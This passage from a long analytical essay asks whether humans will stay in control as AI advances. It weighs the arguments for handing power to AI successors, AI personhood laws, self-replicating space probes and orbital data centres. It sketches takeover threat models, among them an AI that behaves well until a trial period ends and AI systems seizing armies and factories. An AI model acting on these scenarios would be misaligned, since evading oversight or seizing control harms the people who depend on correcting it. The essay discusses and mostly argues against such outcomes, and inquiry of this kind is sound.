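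He proposes changing what competition rewards. A society could tax those who sacrifice everything to growth and subsidise those who don't, so that living a worthwhile life would no longer be a competitive disadvantage. He argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy would work, which would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

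The growth example shows why one country might struggle to do this alone. To stop the AI-directed share from rising, its government would have to transfer about 21% of AI-directed resources to human direction every year. After ten years, its AI sector would be about a tenth the size of a neighbour's, if the two had started equal and the neighbour had transferred nothing. Few governments would accept falling so far behind a hostile neighbour.

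Countries could avoid the problem without sharing a government if they all adopted the same rule. They would need to check compliance and make the penalty for cheating larger than the gain. This is Mohseni's condition applied to countries instead of AI variants. Enforcement is easiest while advanced AI depends on a few chip factories. It gets harder as the gap in growth rates that makes an agreement necessary widens, because countries then gain more by breaking the agreement.

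## Handing over control on purpose

Agreements that stop AI from outgrowing people would keep humans in charge only if humans wanted that, and some researchers think humans shouldn't insist on it. People could delegate decisions to an AI they judged wiser than themselves, or share power with AI systems by giving them political standing, such as legal rights or votes. More radically, they could accept AI as humanity's successor and step aside, or merge with machines and try to become the successor themselves.

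### Delegating to a wiser AI

Many countries let central banks set interest rates, partly because they expect central banks to make better decisions than politicians facing an election. Parliaments can take this power back, so they remain in charge. People might want to delegate most important decisions to AI irrevocably, even though this sounds reckless, because a dictator could also take back any power that voters can take back.

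In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known scheme of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agreed. The scheme would allow today's moral opinions to change, whereas an AI that enforced the morality of 1700 might still be protecting slavery. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has nevertheless said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered moral questions for itself.

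Few people would want the morality of 1700, but Davis's worry is reasonable because nobody could check the AI's answer. If its answer was that wiser humans would want something most people hate, people couldn't tell whether they or the AI were mistaken. A trial period would reveal some honest errors, but it would help much less against a system that behaved well until the trial ended.

### The successor view

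The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea that machines would replace humans. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to reach general human competence between 2030 and 2040 and then surpass it. In his view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new. In his earlier book *Mind Children*, he described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but insisted that this was not oblivion.

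Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, holds a similar view today. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he calls AI the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He argues that people will be able to improve the minds they design because they will understand them, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. Sutton says people can choose whether to see these minds as strangers or as offspring to be proud of, and he warns against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first".

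Neither of them sets out a formal argument, but the moral case for succession goes roughly like this:

1. A future is good because of what the minds in it experience, understand and create, whatever species they belong to.
2. Machine minds could do these things as well as humans, and eventually much better.
3. A future that machines ran could therefore be better than one that humans ran.
4. People who want the future to go well should be willing to let machines inherit it.

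The first step is hard to reject outright. If a friendly and intelligent alien were in pain, its pain would matter even though it wasn't human. The fourth step is much weaker. Parents can accept that other people's children matter as much as their own and still not leave them the house. A cleverer neighbour who would make better use of the house has no claim to it either. Going from "machines could do more with the future" to "humans should give it to them" requires believing that people should always do whatever produces the most value, even if they lose their own place in the world. Some philosophers believe this, but most people don't live by it.

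Sutton relies more on the argument that succession is inevitable. He argues that no government or organisation can speak for all of humanity, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he says, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that AI or AI-enhanced humans will take over.

His last premise also underlies the gorilla problem, and the same objections apply, since people decide what they build and which permissions they grant. Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable wouldn't make it desirable, just as the certainty of death isn't a reason to hasten it. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) nevertheless argued that if AI is the universe's inevitable next step, people should embrace it with courage and pride.

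He also tells Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If succession is coming because nobody can organise humanity to stop it, it will affect everyone, including people who object.

### Whether the successor would be worth having

Patel accepts Sutton's four premises but doesn't find kinship reassuring. He points out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were descendants. He suggests treating AI as parents treat children. Parents don't plan a child's whole career, but they try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts it, but says people educate their children without settling that question.

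Patel's argument is stronger. Sutton's doubt about universal values makes it harder to call a successor worthy, because worthiness needs some standard. Parents also have an advantage over AI developers, because a child inherits a human brain and grows up among humans, so even a rebellious one usually ends up recognisably like other people. Competition could also change a successor's values after the handover, as in Bostrom's scenarios of minds that give up play and love.

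It is also uncertain whether machines would experience anything. If they didn't, a civilisation of intelligent machines might build great things that nobody enjoyed. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues from the structure of current artificial neural networks that they are unlikely to be conscious. Even if they were, Hoel and Aguirre think they would lack a single, lasting subject, since one model can run as many copies at once. However, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25% to 30% for the chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

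The successor view could still be right despite this much uncertainty. Suppose an AI-run future would be ten times as good as a human-run one if the AI systems were conscious and wanted worthwhile things, and worth nothing otherwise. Suppose also there is a 30% chance that they are conscious and, if they are, a 50% chance that they want worthwhile things. Handing over control now would then have 1.5 times the expected value of keeping it permanently.

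But people who waited until they knew the answer, and handed over only if it was favourable, could expect 2.35. Waiting would be better unless the delay wasted more than about 36% of the future's value, so even someone who accepts the moral case for succession has a good reason to keep humans in charge for now. The calculation assumes that people will eventually find out the answer and still be able to choose when they do.

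### Merging and uploading

Merging with AI appeals to people who admire humanity's possible successors but don't want to be left behind. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) expected people to replace worn-out body parts first, then augment their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely using nanotechnology. Uploading would replace the whole brain in one step.

The idea still has admirers in the AI industry. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) reports a researcher's account of a dinner in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. One anecdote doesn't show how common this view is, and nobody has yet uploaded a human mind.

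If a scan produced a digital copy of a person but left the original alive, the original would still grow old. Gradual replacement avoids this problem but can make it unclear who is in control. Suppose an implant doubles a person's total thinking capacity every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years, the brain does about 0.1% of the thinking. A human is still in charge if the brain can overrule the implant, but if it simply approves what the implant suggests, the person has delegated to an AI.

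Moravec would let people make this choice individually. On Earth, they could improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, a public income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a home there.

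Moravec's version of the successor view gives more weight to consent than most, because nobody has to convert. But he also expects beings in space that fall behind their neighbours to be "eaten", with their matter and useful thoughts serving someone else's goals. He thinks this might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late, so leaving would become a worse option the longer people took to decide.

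### Legal and political standing

Humans could also share power with AI systems by making them legal persons. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because it is convenient. Hoel and Aguirre trace the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who explained in about 1250 how a monastery could have rights without a soul.

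*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can divide up. A state might, for example, let people sue an AI system without letting it vote. Some parts of the bundle matter much more for dominance than others, since being sued gives a system little power, while owning property lets it accumulate wealth and voting gives it a direct share in the final decision.

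Giving AIs the vote is especially dangerous because software is easy to copy. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a single company could create huge numbers of digital voters. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that ran 51 million copies could win every election. Humans could hardly take the vote away from the copies, because the copies could vote on that too. Moravec himself opposed votes for robots. He expected taxes on robot companies to pay everyone a pension, and thought the vote would be one of the few advantages humans could still use to protect that pension.

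Hoel and Aguirre think almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, explains one way this could happen. Law develops by analogy, so American lawyers could argue from corporations' existing rights to similar rights for AI. But the history of corporations doesn't fully support the idea of a slide. They have owned property for centuries without getting a vote in national elections, although many have gained plenty of influence in other ways.

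Supporters of limited rights answer that an AI with something to lose has a reason to obey the law, as Salib and Goldstein argue about property. AI Frontiers adds that a judge could punish a lawbreaking system by cutting off its compute, which might work even on one that felt nothing. As with property rights, though, whether the threat works depends on who enforces the law.

### Laws that bar or grant personhood

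Several American states have moved to rule out AI personhood in advance. AI Frontiers counts such bills in 12 states since 2022, and four of the bills had become law by September 2026.

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | Ban on legal personhood for AI | Became law in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software, hardware and any machine from the meaning of "person" | Became law in April 2026 |
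| Oklahoma | Ban on legal personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Missouri and Ohio | Would declare AI non-sentient and bar it from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office | Bills introduced |
| Kentucky | Would state that AI isn't a person | Requested for the 2027 session |
| Delaware | Would create a company that an AI agent runs | Draft awaiting the January 2027 session |

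These bills attract strong support. Tennessee's passed by 93 votes to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that its sponsors cited robot chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office. Ohio's sponsor instead cites the doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and Oklahoma's wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. A Kentucky lawmaker has a similar concern about criminals using AI to avoid responsibility, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

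The laws change little immediately, since AI systems had no legal rights anyway. They mainly stop judges from recognising such rights. The Regulatory Review criticises them for settling an open scientific question with no expiry date, and contrasts them with Britain's approach to animals, in which a standing committee advises Parliament as the science develops. It also reports a pending court challenge to Utah's law. A later legislature can repeal these laws like any other statute, so they and the protection they offer humans are less permanent than critics fear or supporters hope.

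AI Frontiers notes that the bans also don't address whether a company, which is already a legal person, can have an AI in charge. Delaware's draft would allow this. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would have much the same legal powers as the AI-run A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, and would need no directors, managers or employees. It would need only a "member", roughly an owner, which could be a person or another company, so there might be several companies between the AIC and the nearest human.

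Delaware's secretary of state and the head of Norm Ai, a company that turns law into software, argued for the plan in Fortune (2026). They said that a ban would fail, and that a legal identity would give people harmed by an AI agent a specific entity to bring claims against. Under the draft, a state committee would choose which companies to admit to a 30-month trial, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. AICs would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity.

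The main objection concerns liability. The member would owe nothing for the company's debts except in cases such as fraud, deliberate lawbreaking or a failure to provide enough capital. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes the law professor David Hoffman, who calls the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about outsourced liability. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, has written to Delaware's governor with similar concerns, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

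The law's expiry date matters more for human dominance than its liability rule. A few experimental companies would pose no threat, and because the trial ends by default, its supporters would have to make the case for renewing it. That protection would weaken if AICs came to employ many people or pay much of the state's tax, because legislators would then have strong reasons to renew the law.

### Care without control

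Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has proposed a way for humans to be safe without being in charge. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep much cleverer AI systems submissive and should try to give them something like maternal instincts instead. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He hopes that an AI that cared for people like a mother wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because it wouldn't want them to die. He admits he doesn't know how to build such an AI.

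A baby has only narrow control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where they live and takes away anything sharp. Unlike children, who grow up, humans might remain dependent for ever. Hinton's proposal is therefore a plan for human welfare after humans lose dominance. It would need a great deal of alignment, and a caring AI might have its own reasons to overrule people, as parents do with their children.

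Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's superintelligence work, rejects this division of roles. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he called for very capable AI that always serves people. He wants it to solve particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, within limits and without much autonomy. Earlier that year he had argued that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious, partly because people would start to demand rights for it.

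Hoel and Aguirre recommend building AI networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They also want every AI system to be registered and controlled by a natural person, and its decisions to be understandable in court. Following their advice on consciousness would weaken the case for letting AI succeed humans, since machines without consciousness would have no experiences to make their future valuable.

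Keeping AI narrow and supervised is the more direct way to preserve dominance, but it faces the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes. Suleyman's principle can bind Microsoft at most, while a law could bind everyone in a country. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems capable of displacing the federal government. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill remains in committee. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements, without which developers could work in other countries.

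### Whose choice it would be

Polls offer little support for the view that AI should succeed humanity. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, about 64% thought that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until they had shown it was safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The survey's wording deserves some caution because the institute, which Aguirre helped to found, campaigns for limits on AI. In a 2023 academic survey by the Sentience Institute, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on creating it. Neither poll asked whether AI should succeed humanity, and opinion in other countries may differ.

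A few developers could make the choice without asking anyone, by releasing a system that people couldn't later control. Sutton plays down the loss by observing that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. That is true, but people have sometimes used what little influence they had to remove a government. People who lack a say today also haven't agreed to let AI companies decide for them.

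Governments would have a better claim to decide, though not a very good one. Even if the United States and China represented their citizens perfectly, a joint decision to hand over control would leave out nearly four-fifths of the world's population.

A worldwide referendum would be fairer, but even a 90% vote in favour would override some 800 million people if everyone on Earth were counted. Democracies can reasonably overrule a minority because it may win a later vote. A permanent handover would remove that chance, and it would also bind people who weren't yet born.

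Defenders of succession can reply that every generation makes irreversible choices for later ones, and that keeping AI subordinate also decides the fate of minds that can't vote. Both points are fair, but if today's humans keep control, a later generation can still give it up. After a handover, humans could regain control only if the new rulers allowed it or failed to prevent it.

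## Who would control other planets

Humans already control Earth and could lose or give up that control, but they have never controlled another planet. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 and came home within days, and today nobody lives beyond Earth orbit. People on Earth direct two NASA rovers on Mars, Curiosity and Perseverance, which were both still driving in December 2025, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

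If anyone settles other planets, machines will probably arrive first and in much larger numbers than people. That alone wouldn't make AI dominant there, because machines can work for people at a distance.

### What the Mars rovers decide

A team of up to 60 engineers operates the wheels, arm and drill of the Mars rover Perseverance, but the rover also makes many decisions itself. For more than two years after it landed in 2021, the team fixed the time of each task in advance. Since October 2023, an AI program called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule as the rover works (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that this raised scientific productivity by more than 10%.

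The rover also does most of its own steering. Maimone and colleagues write that it has driven over 90% of its distance autonomously, though their breakdown by driving mode gives only about 75%. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's Claude models plan the route for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they first tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Buntz (2026) reports in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* that engineers estimate this method halves route-planning time.

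Humans have not lost any control by letting the Perseverance rover steer itself on Mars. The rover works out how to get round a boulder, but people decide where it should go and mark areas it must avoid. They can also change their plans for it. NASA designed Perseverance to travel 20 km, then decided to keep it working for more than another decade, so engineers retested its motor designs for a total of 100 km and changed how it releases its brakes. Humans would still be dominant if machines like this worked on every planet in the solar system, as long as people could correct the machines.

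### Why machines travel better than people

People in space need air, water, food and protection from radiation, and they usually want to come back. A machine needs power and spare parts, and it can be switched off during a long journey. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory to build more ships would weigh thousands of tonnes, whereas a machine that could copy itself might weigh 30 grams. Getting the human ship to the same speed would take tens of millions of times as much energy.

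Radiation damages machines too, but engineers can work around some of the damage in ways that doctors can't for an astronaut's damaged cells. The Perseverance rover's main computers are radiation-hardened and slow. It also carries an ordinary commercial processor that is more than 20 times faster, but whose memory has begun to fail. Maimone and colleagues describe finding at least 46 unreliable memory cells and writing software to avoid them. The rover now does the affected calculation more than once and compares the answers.

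The biggest advantage would come from a machine that could build copies of itself from local rock and sunlight, because only one would have to arrive. Nobody has built such a machine, even on Earth. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could run mines and chip factories without people. Doing so on an asteroid would be even harder because there would be no suppliers nearby.

These disadvantages come more from human bodies than from human minds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond could in principle store the brain connections of everyone in Britain along with all the world's data. If human minds could be uploaded to computers, and if uploads counted as human, humans could travel about as easily as machines.

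### How distance weakens control

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million km from Earth, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to get there. A driver on Earth would see a rover heading for a cliff minutes late, so rovers have to make some decisions on their own.

Slow communication doesn't prevent political control. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although for much of that time a letter and its reply could take well over a year. It kept control because it could send soldiers and officials, and because the colony depended on trade with the rest of the empire. A delay of 22 minutes between Earth and Mars is far shorter. People on Earth could govern machines on Mars as long as the machines waited for permission before doing anything important, or needed something that only Earth could supply.

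Machines around other stars would be harder to correct from Earth because signals take years to arrive. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so a message and its reply take 8.4 years. If a self-copying machine there developed a fault, and the number of faulty machines doubled every year, there would be about 340 of them by the time a correction arrived, even if people on Earth sent it as soon as they saw the fault. At a distance of 20 light-years, there would be about a trillion. The correction might still work if every machine accepted it, but if it failed, people would not get a second chance for decades.

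People could instead fix the machines' goals before launch. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming and that it could remain unchangeable. The probes would carry out that decision-maker's wishes, but people alive later would have no say, so it would be odd to call them dominant on other planets.

### Earth's share of the Sun

The fraction of sunlight in Yudkowsky's argument about sparing the Earth comes from a short calculation. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million km. Earth blocks a disc of radius *r*, about 6,371 km. Its share is therefore

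π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Humans could keep every acre of Earth and still hold only 0.000000045% of the solar system's main source of energy.

People's welfare might hardly suffer if humans controlled only Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, of which Earth receives some 170,000 terawatts. That is more than 8,000 times the rate at which humanity uses energy now, and over 20 megawatts for each of eight billion people. Collecting it all would ruin the planet, but a tiny fraction would support a very comfortable life. Humans would be almost completely disempowered relative to whoever controlled the rest of the Sun's output, without losing anything they have now.

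Nick Bostrom has argued that failing to settle space would be tragic because trillions of worthwhile lives would never exist, as Émile Torres, a philosopher who disagrees, explains in Nautilus. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument would see humanity's confinement to Earth as an enormous loss, unless the machines elsewhere had worthwhile lives too. Someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to be safe and free might not care who controls other planets.

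But having only a small share could leave humans unsafe. A group that controlled just one millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,200 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The usual design for collecting a star's energy is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors in orbit around it. A swarm that surrounded the Sun inside Earth's orbit would leave Earth dark unless its owners left a gap, so humans would keep their planet only as long as the owners allowed it.

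### Probes that copy themselves

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how much effort it would take to reach other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no aliens in such a large and old universe, rather than to study AI takeover. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that any task people can perform can be automated.

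The project starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet, throw the material into space and turn half of it into collectors, which beam energy back to speed up the digging. Each batch of material takes five years to process. On these figures, a square kilometre of panels can lift enough material in that time to make more than 600 square kilometres of collectors. Because each round multiplies the energy supply, the machines take Mercury apart completely in about 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

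The swarm then powers launchers that send probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which copies itself on arrival. Most probes also need a rocket to slow down, and the type of rocket largely determines how much energy the launch takes.

| How the probe stops | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Time the swarm needs |
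|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket; the expansion of the universe slows it | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the title are the launch time alone in the slowest of these cases. The journeys take millions or billions of years. On arrival in a galaxy, each replicator would build a new swarm and send probes to the other stars in that galaxy, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

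The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions. A replicator of 500 tonnes, the weight of a detailed design from 1980, would raise the six hours to 11,400 years, which is very short on a cosmic scale but a long time to keep a project going. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest points of their analysis. The number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. They calculate that about 31 per galaxy would be enough for the longest trips at 99% of light speed, but ten times as much dust would raise that to 31<sup>10</sup>, or hundreds of trillions.

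The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is also evidence about how easily civilisations can expand through space. Travelling at half the speed of light, civilisations from more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached Earth by now if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody knows whether such civilisations are extremely rare, whether they stay hidden or at home, or whether expansion is harder than this calculation implies. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping that considers only how often expanding civilisations appear, how fast they spread and when they start. He leaves out the engineering because guesses about advanced technology tend to become outdated.

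The first 31 years of the project matter more for human dominance than the later journey to other galaxies. If anything like the Mercury scheme is possible, the group that starts it could go from one square kilometre of solar panels to capturing most of the Sun's output within a human lifetime, and the project would look small for most of that time. Human owners who kept control of their machines would gain more power than any government has ever had. If the machines stopped obeying them, humans could lose control of the rest of the solar system while still holding every city on Earth.

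### Races among settlers

Competition to settle other stars could change what the settlers are like. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumes that settlers have varied values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first gets it. He argues that the settlers at the front will then be those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the original settlers wanted.

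He reasons that if a colony launches *N* ships and one in *A* survives, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. If one ship in 100 survives, a colony that saves up to launch 1,000 ships founds ten. Settlers who left earlier with only 200 ships would found two, which is still enough to multiply, and they would reach the next stars first. Others could beat them by leaving even earlier. This continues until *N*/*A* falls to 1, when each colony at the front puts everything into launching ships and on average only one of them survives. Creatures that need air and food would do badly under this kind of selection, which also favours fast growth among AI systems.

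Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection depends on colonists spreading in short hops. It needs many generations, and their probes would cross the universe in two or three, so the founders' values could last. This is a good reply if long flights are practical, which depends on the assumptions about dust and rockets. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement would be much easier to reach while everyone still lived around one star.

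Starting from the same place also makes the race very unequal. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups that set out together and can see each other's plans. The richer group wins everything, because it can send a slightly faster probe to each of its rival's targets. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the poorer group, because the richer one can do the same. The poorer group's best options are to launch early in secret or to send probes at the highest speed they can survive, given damage from dust and heat, since extra resources bring no further advantage at that speed.

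Launching first isn't always wise. It pays to wait *t* years for a faster ship if

*t* < *L*/*v*<sub>1</sub> − *L*/*v*<sub>2</sub>,

where *L* is the distance and *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the slower and faster speeds. A star ten light-years away takes 20 years to reach at half the speed of light and 12.5 years at 80% of it, so settlers should wait up to 7.5 years for the better ship. This could give people some time to decide what they want before a race began. Sandberg also assumes that nobody can take resources that somebody else has claimed, which would make early claims permanent.

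In a thought experiment on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), two neighbouring civilisations expand into space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts only want to expand as quickly as possible. If the two start 1,000 light-years apart and both travel at almost the speed of light, a ten-year delay still leaves the Eudaimonians with about 49.5% of the space instead of half, because they are closer to many of the stars. They lose far more if caring about happiness makes their ships permanently slower, since the Locusts eventually go around them.

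Humans and AI systems would start from the same solar system, not 1,000 light-years apart, so Sandberg's result would apply and the side with more resources would take nearly everything. If humans held only Earth and AI systems controlled the rest of the Sun's energy, humans would have almost no chance in a race for other planets, even with identical technology.

### Human settlers who go their own way

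People might settle Mars themselves and later declare independence from Earth. Governments on Earth would then lose control of Mars, but humans would still be dominant there. After many generations, it could be less clear whether the settlers were still human. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity and very little protection from radiation, so settlers would have good reasons to alter their own bodies or their children's. Whether their descendants counted as human would depend on the same questions of continuity that uploads raise.

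Torres argues in *Nautilus*, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. The worry is that separated populations become strangers, who have reason to strike first if they have powerful weapons and no common government. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Separation needn't lead to war, since neighbouring countries have often kept the peace without a common government, but the settlers Torres has in mind could become far more different from each other than any two countries are.

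Settlers would also depend on machines much more than people on Earth do. If AI systems ran a Martian town's air supply, the inhabitants could hardly switch them off in a conflict, because they would need that air to survive. People on Earth who stopped using AI might be poorer, but they would still have air. A settlement could keep manual controls and people trained to use them, at some cost. Without these, its inhabitants would have very little leverage over the AI systems from the day they arrived, even if humans formally governed the town.

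### Who may own what in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids any country to claim the Moon or another celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Countries are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise it. They keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch and register.

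The treaty is less clear about what companies may take. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing in international waters, where a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The comparison works for a few tonnes of ice but is strained for something like the Mercury scheme, which would consume the whole planet.

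For now the treaty favours human control, because it makes a government answerable for every machine in space. But its rule on jurisdiction covers objects that a country has launched, and copies that a machine builds of itself on Mars, out of Martian iron, are never launched. Lawyers could probably close this gap by treating the copies as the property of the original machine's owner. Enforcement would be harder, because a country can leave the treaty a year after giving notice and there is no police force in space. Hanson also doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling near the speed of light.

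### Computing in orbit

On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, the first large step towards putting AI itself in space. In its application, quoted in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, SpaceX described such data centres as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy its star produces.

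SpaceX's constellation of a million orbital data centres would be a very small step towards capturing all of the Sun's power. Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would generate up to 250 gigawatts, four or five times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. The Sun's output is about 1.5 quadrillion times greater than that.

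Even SpaceX's plan for a million data-centre satellites may never be carried out. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) calls it unproven. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned against it, with concerns including collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites. Wall's *Green light for Starmind* (2026) notes that people have launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957. SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry up to 60 of the company's next communications satellites, which should last about five years. If the data-centre satellites were similar, keeping a million of them in orbit would take about nine launches every day. SpaceX hopes to launch the first in the third quarter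 of 2027, and Google and the company Starcloud have already launched test satellites.

Moving data centres into orbit would reduce ordinary people's leverage. American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, CBS News reports, but towns cannot vote to keep satellites out of orbit. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, sees the lack of neighbours who might object as one of the advantages of space, according to Wall.

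National governments would keep much more leverage. The FCC's permission lapses if SpaceX has no working satellite by November 2033, and a government could also ground the rockets or shut the stations that link the satellites to Earth. Factories on Earth would also have to build every replacement satellite. If people stopped sending replacements, most of the network would fail within about five years, unless machines could by then make them in space.

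## Whether the loss would be permanent

People who lost control of orbiting data centres could wait for the satellites to wear out, but they might never regain control of the world's factories and armies. The speed of the loss wouldn't determine whether it was permanent.

| | People can regain control | People can't regain control |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | AI agents take over a company's data centres on a Friday, and the authorities cut the power on Monday | AI systems seize the world's armed forces and automated factories within a week and put down every revolt |
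| Gradual loss | A government hands its welfare decisions to AI over 20 years, then hires and trains people to take them back | AI replaces everyone who could run a power grid, a court or an army over 60 years, and people have no way to make it step aside |

The speed of the loss would affect what people had left to rebuild with. After a sudden seizure, millions of engineers, soldiers and officials would still know how to do their jobs, so they could rebuild quickly if they found a way to remove the AI systems. After a slow loss, those skills might be gone. But any group that could overpower the whole world in a week could probably put down a revolt too.

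### Fixed values and lost control

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make possible extreme forms of lock-in lasting millions of years or more. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

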